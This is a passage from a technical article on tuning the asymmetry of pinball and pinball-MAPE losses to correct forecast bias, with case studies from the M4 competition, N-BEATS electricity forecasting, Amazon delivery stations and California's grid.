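Under pinball-MAPE, the forecast stays at 6 as τ rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and the next small increase moves it to 8. The forecast for the die, which is 2 under MAPE, also moves in jumps. Any τ between 0.61 and 0.75 gives a forecast of 3, and a τ just above 0.75 gives 4. At the boundary, about 0.748, every forecast from 3 to 4 has the same expected loss, so no τ singles out the mean of 3.5. Real demand data often consist of small whole numbers, so a team whose forecast doesn't move when it changes τ may not have changed τ enough to reach the next value.

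As with MAPE itself, fitting a linear model requires only a standard program that accepts weights of $1/y$, such as the quantile regression routine described in SAS's *Quantile Regression as an Optimization Problem*.

The N-BEATS paper suggests that the same tilt could work for other measures, such as sMAPE and root mean squared error. For squared error the theory already exists. If the loss multiplies the squared error by τ for under-forecasts and 1 − τ for over-forecasts, the optimal forecast is the τ-expectile, which Gneiting credits to Newey and Powell (1987). It balances the sizes of the errors instead of their number:

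$$\tau\;\mathbb{E}\left[\max(Y-\hat{y},0)\right]=(1-\tau)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\max(\hat{y}-Y,0)\right]$$

At τ = 0.5 the expectile is the mean. At τ = 2/3, which makes under-forecasts count twice as much as over-forecasts, the shop's expectile is 12, where the under-forecasts add up to 20 units and the over-forecasts to 40. An expectile suits a team that starts from an unbiased forecast and wants to move it up or down, but outliers affect it more than they affect a quantile. For example, the shop's expectile would go up if the best week's sales rose from 24 to 124.

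### Reaching the mean

For a lognormal outcome there is a formula for the τ that removes the bias. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable and $z_\tau=\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$ for its τ-quantile, the two optimal forecasts are

$$\text{pinball: } e^{\mu+\sigma z_\tau}\qquad\qquad\text{pinball-MAPE: } e^{\mu-\sigma^2+\sigma z_\tau}$$

The mean is $e^{\mu+\sigma^2/2}$. Setting each forecast equal to it gives $z_\tau=\sigma/2$ for the pinball loss and $z_\tau=1.5\,\sigma$ for pinball-MAPE, so the values of τ that remove the bias are

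$$\tau=\Phi(\sigma/2)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\tau=\Phi(1.5\,\sigma)$$

When $\sigma$ is 0.5, these are 0.60 and 0.77. The second value is higher because it corrects for the $1/y$ weights as well as the gap between the median and the mean.

With these settings, a forecaster with a perfect predictive distribution would issue the same number under either loss, but the choice still matters when one model is trained on many series. Under the pinball loss, the largest series have most of the influence on the model, as Wolff and colleagues showed at Amazon, while pinball-MAPE counts percentage errors equally in large and small series. This is a good reason to keep the percentage weights and correct their bias with τ instead of switching to the plain pinball loss.

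### What removing the bias costs

If the predictive distribution is correct, moving a forecast away from a metric's optimum worsens its expected score on that metric, by an amount that depends on how far the forecast moves. For a lognormal outcome with a median of 100 and a $\sigma$ of 0.5, the MAPE optimum is 77.9 and the mean is 113.3. The table gives the optimal forecast for each τ, its distance from the mean, and the error measure that the loss equals, or is half of, at τ = 0.5.

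| τ | Pinball forecast | Relative to mean | MAE | Pinball-MAPE forecast | Relative to mean | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 88.1 | −22% | 44.6 | 68.6 | −39% | 39.3% |
| 0.5 | 100.0 | −12% | 43.4 | 77.9 | −31% | 38.3% |
| 0.6 | 113.5 | +0.2% | 44.8 | 88.4 | −22% | 39.5% |
| 0.7 | 130.0 | +15% | 49.8 | 101.2 | −11% | 43.9% |
| 0.8 | 152.3 | +34% | 61.1 | 118.6 | +5% | 53.9% |
| 0.9 | 189.8 | +67% | 87.8 | 147.8 | +30% | 77.4% |

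Forecasting the mean instead of the median raises the MAE by only about 3%, from 43.4 to 44.7. Forecasting the mean instead of the MAPE optimum raises MAPE from 38.3% to 50.5%, a relative increase of about a third. A manager who judges forecasts by MAPE would see the second change as a serious loss of accuracy, even though it removes a 31% shortfall.

Small shifts are cheap because the slope of the expected loss is zero at the optimum. A slightly higher forecast loses on the over-forecasts almost exactly what it gains on the under-forecasts. Arellano (2009), in *Quantile methods*, shows that the slope of the expected pinball loss then increases at a rate equal to the probability density $f$ of the outcome. A shift of $d$ units therefore adds about $\tfrac{1}{2}f d^2$ to the pinball loss. MAE is twice the pinball loss at τ = 0.5, so

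$$\text{MAE}(\hat{y})-\text{MAE}(\text{median})\approx f(\text{median})\;d^2$$

In the example, the density at the median is 0.0080 per unit. Moving the forecast 13.3 units from the median to the mean adds 1.4 to the MAE by the formula, and the exact increase is 1.3. For a shift of 30 units, the formula gives 7.2 and the exact increase is 6.4, because the density falls as the forecast moves up. Doubling a shift roughly quadruples the increase in MAE until the forecast is far from most outcomes, where each further unit adds almost one unit to the MAE.

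The same rule explains why MAPE rises so much more. On a logarithmic scale, the mean is three times as far from the MAPE optimum as from the median, so the increase should be about nine times as large. MAPE rises fastest in the last part of the move. Raising τ from 0.5 to 0.6 in the pinball-MAPE lifts the forecast by 10.5 units and adds 1.2 percentage points to MAPE. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.77 lifts the forecast by about as much, 11.5 units, but adds 6.1 points. A team that can't accept a MAPE of 50% could stop at τ = 0.6, which would remove nearly a third of the shortfall for a tenth of the full increase in MAPE.

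Moving the forecast from the MAPE optimum to the mean lowers the MAE from 47.5 to 44.7 and the root mean squared error from 70.0 to 60.4. The team loses accuracy in percentage terms but gains accuracy in units, which is usually what matters for a warehouse, so the choice is not simply between accuracy and low bias. The calculation assumes that the metric is the only cause of the bias. If a model over-forecasts because of a fault in how it was built, a lower τ can improve both MAPE and bias.

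High values of τ have a further cost, because extreme quantiles are harder to estimate. Arellano gives the approximate standard error of a quantile from $N$ independent observations:

$$\frac{\sqrt{\tau(1-\tau)}}{f(q_\tau)\,\sqrt{N}}$$

where $q_\tau$ is the quantile. With 100 observations in the example, this is 6.3 units for the median, 7.2 for the 0.6-quantile and 16.2 for the 0.9-quantile. The ordinary average has a standard error of 6.0, so someone who only wants the mean of this distribution would do slightly better to estimate it directly.

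The bottom rows of the table also show how quickly a high τ inflates forecasts. For this reason, *Reliable Grid Forecasting* (2026) avoids training on a single high quantile, even though it deals with electricity systems in which under-forecasts do more harm than over-forecasts. Its models learn several quantiles at once, with an extra penalty to discourage systematic over-forecasting, which could otherwise make a model look safe.

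### One τ for many series

A model that learns from many series usually has one τ for all of them, and that can't remove the bias from each. On a logarithmic scale, the gap between the pinball-MAPE forecast and the mean is

$$\log\frac{\hat{y}}{\text{mean}}=\sigma z_\tau-1.5\,\sigma^2$$

The first term is the correction from τ, which grows in proportion to $\sigma$. The second is the downward bias from MAPE, which grows with the square of $\sigma$. For a given τ above one half, the two cancel at only one level of uncertainty, so forecasts are too high for series with less uncertainty and too low for series with more. The plain pinball loss has the same problem, with $0.5\,\sigma^2$ in place of $1.5\,\sigma^2$.

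Suppose a team chooses the τ that suits series with a $\sigma$ of 0.3, which is 0.56 for the pinball loss and 0.67 for pinball-MAPE:

| σ | τ needed, pinball | Forecast relative to mean at τ = 0.56 | τ needed, pinball-MAPE | Forecast relative to mean at τ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | +1.0% | 0.56 | +2.9% |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.0% | 0.67 | −0.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | −4.8% | 0.77 | −14.4% |
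| 1 | 0.69 | −29.5% | 0.93 | −65.4% |

With pinball-MAPE at τ = 0.67, the bias can make a forecast at most about 3.3% too high, but there is no such limit on how low it can make forecasts for volatile series. The plain pinball loss leaves those forecasts less biased because it has a smaller downward bias to correct.

An unbiased total can hide these differences. For example, three products might each have mean sales of 100, with $\sigma$ values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. At τ = 0.67, their pinball-MAPE forecasts add up to 288, about 4% too low. Raising τ to 0.72 brings the total to almost exactly 300, but the first two forecasts are then 4% too high and the third is 8% too low. The company would stock slightly too much of the two more predictable products and run short of the least predictable one.

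The same problem occurs within a single series when uncertainty differs across forecast horizons. If $\sigma$ is 0.1 for next month and 0.3 for next year, a τ of 0.56 in the pinball-MAPE removes the bias from next month's forecast but leaves next year's almost 9% too low. A separate τ for each horizon, or for each group of series with similar uncertainty, would correct the bias better.

The problem also occurs when the data aren't skewed. Arellano shows that when outcomes differ only in their mean and spread, each quantile is the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation. For two products with normally distributed demand, a mean of 100 and standard deviations of 5 and 40, setting τ = 0.6 raises the first forecast by 1.3 units and the second by 10.1. This is useful if the aim is to hold more spare stock of the volatile product, but it is a poor way to correct a model that is 5%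 too low on everything, because that correction has to be the same percentage for both products.

Adjusting a forecast through τ is hardest when demand is intermittent. For the product that sells nothing on 60% of days and 5 units on the others, minimizing the pinball loss gives a forecast of 0 for any τ below 0.6 and 5 for any τ above it. At exactly 0.6, all forecasts from 0 to 5 have the same expected loss. No τ reliably produces a forecast of 2 units a day, the product's average sales, but minimizing squared error does so without tuning.

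## Tuning the asymmetry on held-out data

The formulas for the τ that makes forecasts unbiased, Φ(σ/2) for the pinball loss and Φ(1.5σ) for pinball-MAPE, assume that the model's predictive distribution is correct. Most fitted models have other faults that can bias forecasts up or down, so teams train the model at several values of τ and measure the bias of each version on validation data.

### The procedure

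1. Choose one measure of bias that fits the decision. For stock or capacity, this is usually the ratio of total forecast to total actual.
2. Train the model at each τ on a grid, such as 0.30 to 0.70 in steps of 0.05, and keep all other settings fixed.
3. Repeat this for several validation periods, moving the end of the training data forward each time. Plot accuracy against bias, with one point for each τ.
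4. Choose τ by a rule written down before anyone sees the results.
5. Retrain the model at that τ on all data up to the test period, and test it once.

If the team changes τ after seeing the test result, the test period has become validation data and the team needs a new one.

Suppose monthly electricity demand is lognormal with a σ of 0.05, and a fault in the model makes its whole predictive distribution 3% too high. Training on pinball-MAPE would give these results:

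| τ | Total forecast relative to actual | MPE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | +2.6% | −2.9% | 4.68% |
| 0.45 | +2.0% | −2.2% | 4.42% |
| 0.40 | +1.3% | −1.6% | 4.22% |
| 0.35 | +0.7% | −0.9% | 4.07% |
| 0.30 | 0.0% | −0.2% | 4.00% |
| 0.25 | −0.8% | +0.5% | 4.00% |

Lowering τ from 0.50 to 0.30 removes the bias and improves MAPE, because the asymmetry offsets a fault in the model. Between 0.30 and 0.25, MAPE hardly changes, but the total forecast falls by almost 0.8 points. MAPE is a poor guide to τ in this range, so the team needs a separate rule for bias.

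One sensible rule is to choose the τ closest to 0.5 at which the confidence interval for the average bias includes zero. This keeps the loss symmetric unless there is clear evidence of bias, though it tends to correct too little. Another is to choose the most accurate version whose bias is within a fixed limit, such as 1%. *Reliable Grid Forecasting* builds a limit of this kind into training by penalizing the median forecast, for example at 24 hours ahead, when average over-forecasting exceeds a "bias budget", which is zero by default.

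The average across validation periods should use each period's signed bias. If a model's forecasts are 3% too high one year and 3% too low the next, the average bias is zero, and no single τ could have corrected both years.

A short calculation can narrow the grid of τ values. Changing τ from 0.5 multiplies the forecast by $e^{\sigma z_\tau}$, so when $\sigma$ is 0.05, removing a 2.6% over-forecast requires a $z_\tau$ of about −0.52, or a τ of 0.30. If the best τ on validation data is far from the calculated value, the model may be overfitting or the errors may be far from lognormal.

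The best values of a model's other settings can depend on τ. *Targeted tuning of random forests for quantile estimation and prediction intervals* (2025) tunes random forests, which average many decision trees, separately for each τ so that the share of outcomes below the forecast is as close to τ as possible. In simulations with a 90% target, Gibbs and colleagues compared correcting this share by adjusting τ, the penalty on large coefficients, or both. Adjusting both gave the most accurate coefficients at every ratio of inputs to observations they tested. It therefore makes sense to recheck the other settings after choosing τ, especially those that limit overfitting.

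### The winning M4 entry

The winning entry in the M4 competition, which covered 100,000 series, used a τ slightly below 0.5 to correct over-forecasting. *M4 Forecasting Competition* (Smyl, Ranganathan and Pasqua, 2018) introduced the method on Uber's website, and *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks* (Smyl, 2020) described it in full. The method uses exponential smoothing, which gives recent values more weight, to estimate the level and seasonal pattern of each series. Neural networks trained on many series then forecast the rest.

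Smyl first expected plain absolute error to suffice as the training loss, because the method had already put all series on a common scale. But the models over-forecast in backtests, in which Smyl removed the end of each series, usually one forecast horizon (18 months for monthly series), and forecast it from the earlier data. Smyl then switched to the pinball loss, with a different τ for each data frequency. The last column below shows how far each setting would lower a forecast if $\sigma$ were 0.1.

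| Data frequency | τ | Change in the forecast at σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 0.50 | 0 |
| Monthly, daily and hourly | 0.49 | −0.25% |
| Weekly | 0.47 | −0.75% |
| Quarterly | 0.45 | −1.25% |

Most of these shifts are tiny, and Smyl does not compare the same model with and without the asymmetry, so the win is weak evidence that the asymmetry helped. Smyl gives more credit to a penalty that keeps the estimated level of each series smooth, and thinks the entry might not have won without it.

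Smyl tentatively attributes the over-forecasting to training the networks on logarithms of the scaled data when the competition measured errors in the original units. This doesn't explain over-forecasting by a well-fitted model. Taking logarithms preserves order, so minimizing absolute error still gives the median, and a τ of 0.45 still gives the 45th percentile. With right-skewed data, this should usually lead to under-forecasting.

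Taking logarithms could still raise forecasts slightly because training runs vary randomly. Suppose the networks predict the right logarithm on average, but their predictions vary between runs with a standard deviation of $s$. Converting each prediction back to the original scale and then averaging makes the forecast too high by a factor of $e^{s^2/2}$, or about 0.1% when $s$ is 0.05 and 0.5% when it is 0.1. Smyl's method averages the forecasts of several runs, so this may have contributed. Averaging the logarithms before converting would be a simple way to test this.

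The prediction intervals suggest a different cause. Smyl trained separate models to give a range that should contain 95% of outcomes, and outcomes exceeded the upper limit less often than they fell below the lower one. The limits are quantiles, so taking logarithms should not bias them either. The whole predictive distribution was probably too high, which would be a modelling fault. The networks may have learned upward trends from many growing series and applied them to series whose growth had slowed.

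The logarithm explanation has persisted anyway. In *Context Neural Networks*, Sriramulu, Bergmeir and Smyl (2024) also attribute a bias to logarithms, and they use a τ of 0.48 to counter it when forecasting electricity use and road traffic. When they tested the model's components, they varied the information it receives from related series but not τ, so their tests can't settle the question.

### Electricity demand in 35 countries

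*N-BEATS neural network for mid-term electricity load forecasting* explains more clearly how its researchers chose τ. They forecast monthly electricity demand in 35 European countries with N-BEATS, a network built from blocks of fully connected layers. Each block forecasts the next 12 months and approximates its own input. The next block receives the part of the input that the approximation missed, and the final forecast is the sum of the blocks' forecasts.

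The researchers tuned the model on data from 2013, retrained it with that year included and tested it on 2014. They tried seven values of τ from 0.30 to 0.60 and chose 0.35 because it gave the lowest bias. They chose seven other settings, such as the number and width of the layers, by the lowest MAPE on 2013. Using separate criteria was sensible because MAPE changes little near its optimum.

In 2014, N-BEATS had a MAPE of 3.78% and an MPE of −0.34%. The ten other methods had MAPEs between 4.37% and 6.18% and MPEs between −1.04% and −3.12%. The negative MPEs mean that all eleven methods over-forecast. Training on MAPE lowers forecasts, and a τ of 0.35 lowers them further, so something else must have raised the N-BEATS forecasts.

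The MAPE gives an estimate of that push. For a lognormal outcome, a MAPE of 3.78% corresponds to a $\sigma$ of about 0.047. A model with the right predictive distribution, trained at τ = 0.35, would then forecast about 2.1% below the mean and have an MPE of about +1.9%. The actual MPE was 2.2 points lower. The estimate is rough because the average MAPE mixes predictable countries with volatile ones, but the gap suggests that the asymmetry was offsetting a fairly large fault.

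MPE itself may account for some of the other methods' apparent over-forecasting, because even a forecast of the true mean has a negative expected MPE. Dudek, Pełka and Smyl (2020), in *A Hybrid Residual Dilated LSTM end Exponential Smoothing Model*, tested many of the same methods on the same data and found percentage errors with standard deviations of 7.3 to 13.6 points. With lognormal outcomes, that much spread would give an unbiased forecast an MPE of roughly −0.5% to −1.8%. A few very large over-forecasts also affect the averages. The paper's hybrid model, ETS+RD-LSTM, has an MPE of −1.11% but a median percentage error of only −0.27%. MPE cannot explain N-BEATS's over-forecasting in the same way, because the forecast that minimizes MAPE has a positive expected MPE.

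The N-BEATS paper also trained its network on the ordinary pinball loss, which gave a MAPE of 4.01% and an MPE of −0.80%. To measure how much of the difference was due to chance in training, it trained 1,024 networks with each loss, drew 100 groups of 64 from each set, and averaged the forecasts within each group. MPE ranged from −0.23% to −0.47% with pinball-MAPE and from −0.73% to −0.91% with the pinball loss. The ranges don't overlap, so random variation in training does not explain the difference.

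But this experiment compares two types of loss, not two values of τ. The ordinary pinball loss gives large series more weight, and Germany's average monthly demand is about 127 times Montenegro's. MAPE and MPE weight the two countries equally, so we should expect a loss with percentage weights to do better on them. Comparing pinball-MAPE at 0.35 with pinball-MAPE at 0.5 would show what τ contributed.

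The test data also cover only one year, so all 100 groups forecast the same 420 values (12 months for each of 35 countries). If the errors varied as much as those in the study by Dudek and colleagues, the standard error of the MPE would be 0.36 to 0.66 percentage points, even if the errors were independent. The N-BEATS paper concludes from a t-test that its model was the only unbiased one. With a standard error this large, an MPE of −0.34% is compatible with no bias or with a bias of 1% in either direction.

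The errors were not independent either. British demand rose in 2014 after a downward trend from 2010 to 2013, and all the models under-forecast it. N-BEATS was among the least accurate there, with a MAPE of 8.10%. The asymmetry probably made N-BEATS's under-forecast worse, because the same τ lowered the forecasts for all 35 countries. In France demand moved the other way, and the forecasts were slightly too high.

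### The same τ in different models

Later work on the same 35 countries shows that a τ chosen for one model can leave a different bias in another. Dudek, Pełka and Smyl revised their hybrid model in *3ETS+RD-LSTM* and again set τ to 0.4. In *Enhanced N-BEATS for Mid-Term Electricity Demand Forecasting*, Kasprzyk, Pełka and colleagues (2024) introduced N-BEATS\*, a successor to N-BEATS that also uses a τ of 0.35. All the results below are for 2014.

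| Model | Training loss | MAPE | MPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETS+RD-LSTM | Pinball on logarithms, τ = 0.4 | 4.48% | −1.11% |
| 3ETS+RD-LSTM | Pinball on logarithms, τ = 0.4 | 4.09% | −0.32% |
| N-BEATS | Pinball-MAPE, τ = 0.35 | 3.78% | −0.34% |
| N-BEATS* | Pinball-MAPE, τ = 0.35, plus squared error | 3.44% | +0.56% |

The revised hybrid model removes each country's yearly mean and spread before training and forecasts them with separate exponential smoothing models. The pinball loss now affects only the forecast pattern of demand within the year. A given τ shifts a forecast in proportion to the uncertainty that enters the loss, and that uncertainty no longer includes uncertainty about the level of demand. The lower bias is therefore probably due more to better forecasts of the level than to the asymmetry.

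N-BEATS* has six blocks instead of three, and each block forecasts a standardized curve before restoring the country's level and spread. Its loss adds a squared-error term, divided by the variance of the 12 months being forecast and multiplied by 0.35. MAPE fell from 3.78% to 3.44%, with the largest improvement in Montenegro. But MPE went from −0.34% to +0.56%, so N-BEATS* became the only model in the comparison to under-forecast. Its bias was also larger than its predecessor's.

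The squared-error term can't easily explain this change. It rewards the mean, so it should raise forecasts that a τ of 0.35 has lowered. Take a country where $\sigma$ is 0.04 and the standard deviation of monthly demand over the year is 10% of its mean. If $d$ is the forecast's relative distance from the mean and the errors are roughly normal, the expected loss is lowest when

$$(0.5-\tau)+\left(\frac{0.4}{\sigma}+\frac{2\lambda}{0.1^2}\right)d=0$$

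where $\lambda$ is the weight of the squared-error term. Without that term, the best forecast at τ = 0.35 is about 1.5% below the mean. With $\lambda$ = 0.35, it is only 0.2% below. The added term cancels most of the asymmetry, so the same τ of 0.35 is a much weaker correction in N-BEATS* than in N-BEATS.

Yet the N-BEATS* forecasts were lower. The changes to the network probably removed some of the upward push on the forecasts, or happened to fit the 2014 data differently. Kasprzyk and colleagues tested versions of the model with one component removed, but report only MAPE and root mean squared error for them. Without the squared-error term, MAPE was 4.25%, worse than that of the original N-BEATS, which also lacked that term. The settings clearly interact, and they list sensitivity to τ as a limitation.

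None of these electricity studies trains one model at several values of τ and reports the bias of each version on test data. Gibbs and colleagues vary τ, but they measure the share of outcomes below the forecast, not the forecast's bias against the mean. The case for tuning τ to remove bias therefore depends more on theory than on direct experiments. A useful experiment would keep the network, the weights and the random starting points fixed, change only τ, and measure bias over several test years.

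### Noisy validation periods and retuning

The bias measured in a single validation year includes both the model's lasting bias and the effects of that year's weather and economy. In the example with a $\sigma$ of 0.05, the unbiased choice of τ was 0.30. If a mild winter reduced demand by 1% in the validation year, every version's forecasts would look about one percentage point too high, and the team would choose a τ of about 0.23. The team's forecasts would be 1% too low in a normal year.

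Adding validation years makes the estimate of a model's average error more precise, but only slowly. If that error has a standard deviation of 1.5 points from year to year, its mean over four independent years still has a standard error of 0.75 points. In the example, changing τ by 0.05 moves the total by about 0.7 points, which is already close to that standard error, so a finer grid would add little.

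Dudek and colleagues justify using a single validation year by citing the strong correlation between errors in different periods during M4. Smyl did find that backtests on the last part of each series agreed closely with backtests on the part before it, but these results were mainly about accuracy. A model with good settings may be accurate two years in a row and still forecast too high in one year and too low in the next. Smyl also thinks the choice of network design was probably overfitted to the backtests, and the same could happen with τ.

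Short series limit how many validation periods a team can use. Twelve of the 35 countries had only five years of data, so validating on 2013 left three years for training, and validating on 2012 would have left two. Smyl usually held out only one period for the same reason. A team could validate on additional periods using only the longer series, if the bias in those series is similar to the bias in the short ones.

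Training itself adds noise. The MPE of a single N-BEATS network varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.39 points. The difference in MPE between two separately trained networks would therefore have a standard deviation of about 0.55 points, almost as much as changing τ by 0.05 would shift the forecast. Averaging 64 networks reduced the standard deviation to 0.05, but doing this for seven values of τ and four validation years would require 1,792 networks. Smaller groups should be enough if every τ uses the same random starting points, because some of the noise then cancels in the comparison.

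A team should retune τ whenever it changes the model, the loss or the preparation of the data, because any of these changes can remove the fault that τ was offsetting. Changes in the data itself are harder to handle. When growth slows, a model at first over-forecasts, and a lower τ looks right. Once the model learns the slower growth from newer data, that lower τ makes its forecasts too low.

Retuning once a year on the last several periods is usually better than reacting to one bad quarter. If the best τ is 0.35 in one validation year and 0.60 in the next, there is no stable bias to correct. The team should then keep the τ derived from the metric and $\sigma$, and look for the cause of the swings.

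## Setting the asymmetry from the costs of errors

Validation data can show which τ removes a bias, but whether a planner would be better off keeping some of it depends on what each kind of error costs. Suppose the shop buys a product for $5, sells it for $8 and recovers $4 for each unit left at the end of the week. Each unit of unmet demand costs $3 in lost profit, and each unsold unit costs $1. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to buy newspapers before seeing the day's demand. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) calls the two costs the underage cost $C_u$ and the overage cost $C_o$.

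If the shop orders exactly its forecast, its expected cost is

$$C_u\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(Y-\hat{y},0)\right]+C_o\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(\hat{y}-Y,0)\right]$$

Dividing by $C_u+C_o$ does not change which forecast is best, and it turns this expression into the expected pinball loss with

$$\tau=\frac{C_u}{C_u+C_o}$$

The best order is therefore the τ-quantile of demand, as for any pinball loss.

If each unit short costs $3 and each unit over costs $1, τ is 0.75 and the best order is 12 units, as found earlier. Ordering 12 costs an average of $10.00 a week, compared with $10.40 for the mean of 10 and $13.60 for the MAPE-optimal forecast of 6. The cheapest forecast is therefore 20% above the mean.

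Only the ratio of the two costs affects τ. *Learning When to Restart* (2025) cites an empirical study of healthcare staffing that found τ values of about 0.67, 0.73 and 0.76 in different examples, which means a missing staff member cost about two to three times as much as a surplus one. Companies that can't put a price on shortages often choose a service level instead, which also implies a cost ratio. A target of meeting all demand in 98% of periods makes sense only if a missing unit costs 49 times as much as a surplus one.

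### Why the margin changes with uncertainty

For normally distributed errors, the cost-based forecast is

$$\hat{y}=\mu+s\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

where $\mu$ is the mean outcome and $s$ is its standard deviation, both given everything the forecaster knows at the time. At 3-to-1 costs, $\Phi^{-1}(0.75)$ is 0.674, so the forecast should be 6.7 units above the mean when $s$ is 10 and 13.5 units above it when $s$ is 20.

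Granger (2001), in *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function*, first published in 1969, suggested the simpler approach of adding the same constant to every forecast. He called this useful but suboptimal. Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, explain that Granger's formula for the best forecast, the mean plus a constant, applies to normally distributed processes whose errors have the same variance in every period, but in economic and financial data the variance often changes.

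Their proof starts by writing the outcome as its mean plus a random error. If the loss depends only on the size and sign of the forecast error, the best shift depends on the distribution of the random error, not on the mean. For a normal distribution and a given loss, the shift depends only on $s$. For other distributions, it can also depend on features such as skewness. Under the pinball loss, the forecaster can skip the formula and read the τ-quantile directly from the predictive distribution.

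The next table shows the expected cost per period at $3 and $1 a unit, with a constant markup of 6.7, which suits periods when $s$ is 10.

| $s$ | Best markup | Cost with no markup | Cost with a markup of 6.7 | Cost with the best markup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | $3.2 | $6.7 | $2.5 |
| 5 | 3.4 | $8.0 | $7.6 | $6.4 |
| 10 | 6.7 | $16.0 | $12.7 | $12.7 |
| 20 | 13.5 | $31.9 | $27.0 | $25.4 |

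When $s$ is below about 4.6, the constant markup costs more than no markup, so adjusting for asymmetric costs while ignoring changes in uncertainty can be worse than not adjusting. Christoffersen and Diebold demonstrate this for linex, a loss that grows roughly exponentially in one direction, and report the same pattern for the piecewise-linear costs used here.

The best markup saves a fixed share of the cost of forecasting the mean, whatever the value of $s$:

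$$1-e^{-z^2/2},\qquad z=\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

Suppose forecast errors are normally distributed and their cost is proportional to their size. Forecasting the quantile that minimizes expected cost, instead of the median, then reduces that cost by 9% when errors in one direction cost twice as much as errors in the other, by 20% at 3 to 1 and by 56% at 9 to 1. The ratio need not be known precisely. If it is really 3 to 1, a company that assumes 2 to 1 pays about 3% more than necessary, and one that assumes 5 to 1 pays about 4% more.

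### Keeping deliberate bias apart from unwanted bias

The newsvendor rule assumes that the predictive distribution is correct. Suppose demand has a mean of 100 and an $s$ of 10, but the model's whole distribution is 5 units too low. At τ = 0.75 the model forecasts 101.7 instead of 106.7, and demand is below the forecast only 57% of the time.

Raising τ to 0.88 would bring the forecast back to 106.7. But anyone who later inferred the costs from that setting would conclude that shortages cost over seven times as much as surpluses. Once someone fixed the fault, the forecast would rise to 111.7, which is 5 units too high. It is safer to derive τ from the costs, keep it at that value and correct the fault separately.

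The check for unwanted bias also changes. A forecast at τ = 0.75 should be too high in 75% of periods. With normal errors, its mean error should be −0.674$s$, so a mean error of zero would indicate a fault.

### Amazon's delivery stations

*Node-Level Financial Optimization in Demand Forecasting* (Casadei, Grupp and colleagues, 2025) describes how Amazon tested cost-based shifts to its forecasts of how many packages each delivery station will handle the following week. If a forecast is too low, the station pays for overtime or outside carriers and may deliver late. If it is too high, staff are idle and Amazon pays its delivery partners for cancelled routes. These costs vary by station. German stations near the Swiss border, for example, face higher wages, which makes overstaffing more expensive and favours lower forecasts.

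For each station, the method estimates the cost per package of past errors in each direction. It counts recent weeks up to ten times to give them more weight, and is meant to exclude costs caused by a later, day-ahead forecast. It then assumes that errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and shifts the forecast to minimise the expected cost. If an over-forecast costs twice as much per package as an under-forecast, the shifted forecast should be too high a third of the time.

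A feedback step compares actual costs with expected costs. If a station's original forecasts were too high or too low on average, the method adds that average error to the next calculation, so it accounts for unwanted bias separately from the cost-based shift. It corrects its cost estimates in the same way.

In a backtest on Amazon's European network for 2024, the method saved $5.1 million. Perfect forecasts would have saved $25.7 million, so the shifts recovered 19.8% of the cost of forecast errors. This is plausible, since the formula above gives 20% when errors in one direction, whichever it is, cost three times as much as errors in the other. Only about 40% of the average shift reduced the forecast error, and the rest increased it. The method still saved money because the errors it avoided cost more than those it added.

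The $5.1 million saving is calculated from a backtest on a past year, although the abstract presents it as achieved. Casadei and colleagues planned a pilot in Italy for January 2025 but give no results from it. Without the extra weight on recent weeks and the removal of day-ahead costs, the calculated saving was still $4.7 million, so most of the gain came from the basic shift. They don't compare station-level shifts with a single shift per country, so the paper doesn't show whether the local detail was worth the effort.

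Their cost model also assigns a cost to every over-forecast package, although warehouses can absorb volumes up to 5% below forecast at no cost by offering staff voluntary time off. The model therefore overstates the cost of small over-forecasts, and the best forecasts are probably a little higher than the ones it produces.

### California's electricity grid

*Reliable Grid Forecasting* starts with market prices to set the asymmetry, although no market price fully reflects the harm from the blackouts that the worst under-forecasts can cause. A utility that under-forecasts has to buy the missing electricity in the real-time market, which costs it extra when the real-time price is above the day-ahead price. The study divides the average amount by which real-time prices exceeded day-ahead prices by the average amount by which they fell below them. Each average counts hours with the opposite price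 difference as zero. For California in 2025, this ratio was between 0.71 and 0.78, which implies a τ of 0.41 to 0.44.

Prices alone would thus favour forecasts slightly below the median. The researchers reject that conclusion for a system where reliability matters, so they multiply the ratio by a "reliability premium" and never let τ fall below 0.5. A 3-to-1 cost ratio would require a premium of about 4, a number that the market data don't determine. The advantage of the premium is that the operator has to state openly how much extra weight it gives to reliability.

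The study also tests a limit on over-forecasting. It retrained four neural networks, originally trained on squared error, to predict the 0.025-, 0.5- and 0.975-quantiles of load 24 hours ahead, with and without a penalty for median forecasts that were too high on average or too often. One network, iTransformer, is a transformer, and the other three are state space models, which carry a running summary of the series forward in time. "Reserve" is the extra capacity, as a percentage of the forecast, that would have covered demand in 99.5% of cases.

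| Model | Mean error (MW), squared error | Mean error (MW), quantiles | Mean error (MW), quantiles with limit | Reserve, squared error | Reserve, quantiles | Reserve, quantiles with limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iTransformer | −109 | −1,862 | −456 | 28.7% | 13.8% | 15.2% |
| S-Mamba | −244 | −405 | −508 | 16.3% | 13.7% | 12.8% |
| PowerMamba | −371 | −480 | −2,027 | 12.9% | 13.7% | 7.4% |
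| Mamba-ProbTSF | −177 | −355 | +326 | 14.9% | 14.2% | 17.5% |

Quantile training halved iTransformer's reserve requirement, but largely by raising the whole forecast, which the researchers call "fake safety". Adding the limit removed three quarters of that over-forecast, kept most of the reduction in reserve and cut MAPE from 10.1% to 5.0%. With the same limit, PowerMamba's forecasts were too high 94% of the time, and its MAPE rose from 4.2% to 9.0%. S-Mamba's over-forecast grew slightly, while Mamba-ProbTSF switched to under-forecasting. A penalty during training doesn't guarantee low bias on new data, so an operator would have to check each model separately.

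The over-forecasting in this experiment was a modelling fault, not a margin based on the costs of errors. The loss weighted the 0.025- and 0.975-quantiles equally, so it did not favour a high median. A correct median would be too high half the time, but iTransformer's was too high 79% of the time. The table covers only median forecasts, so it doesn't show how a forecast at the cost-based τ would have performed.

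### Inferring the asymmetry from past errors

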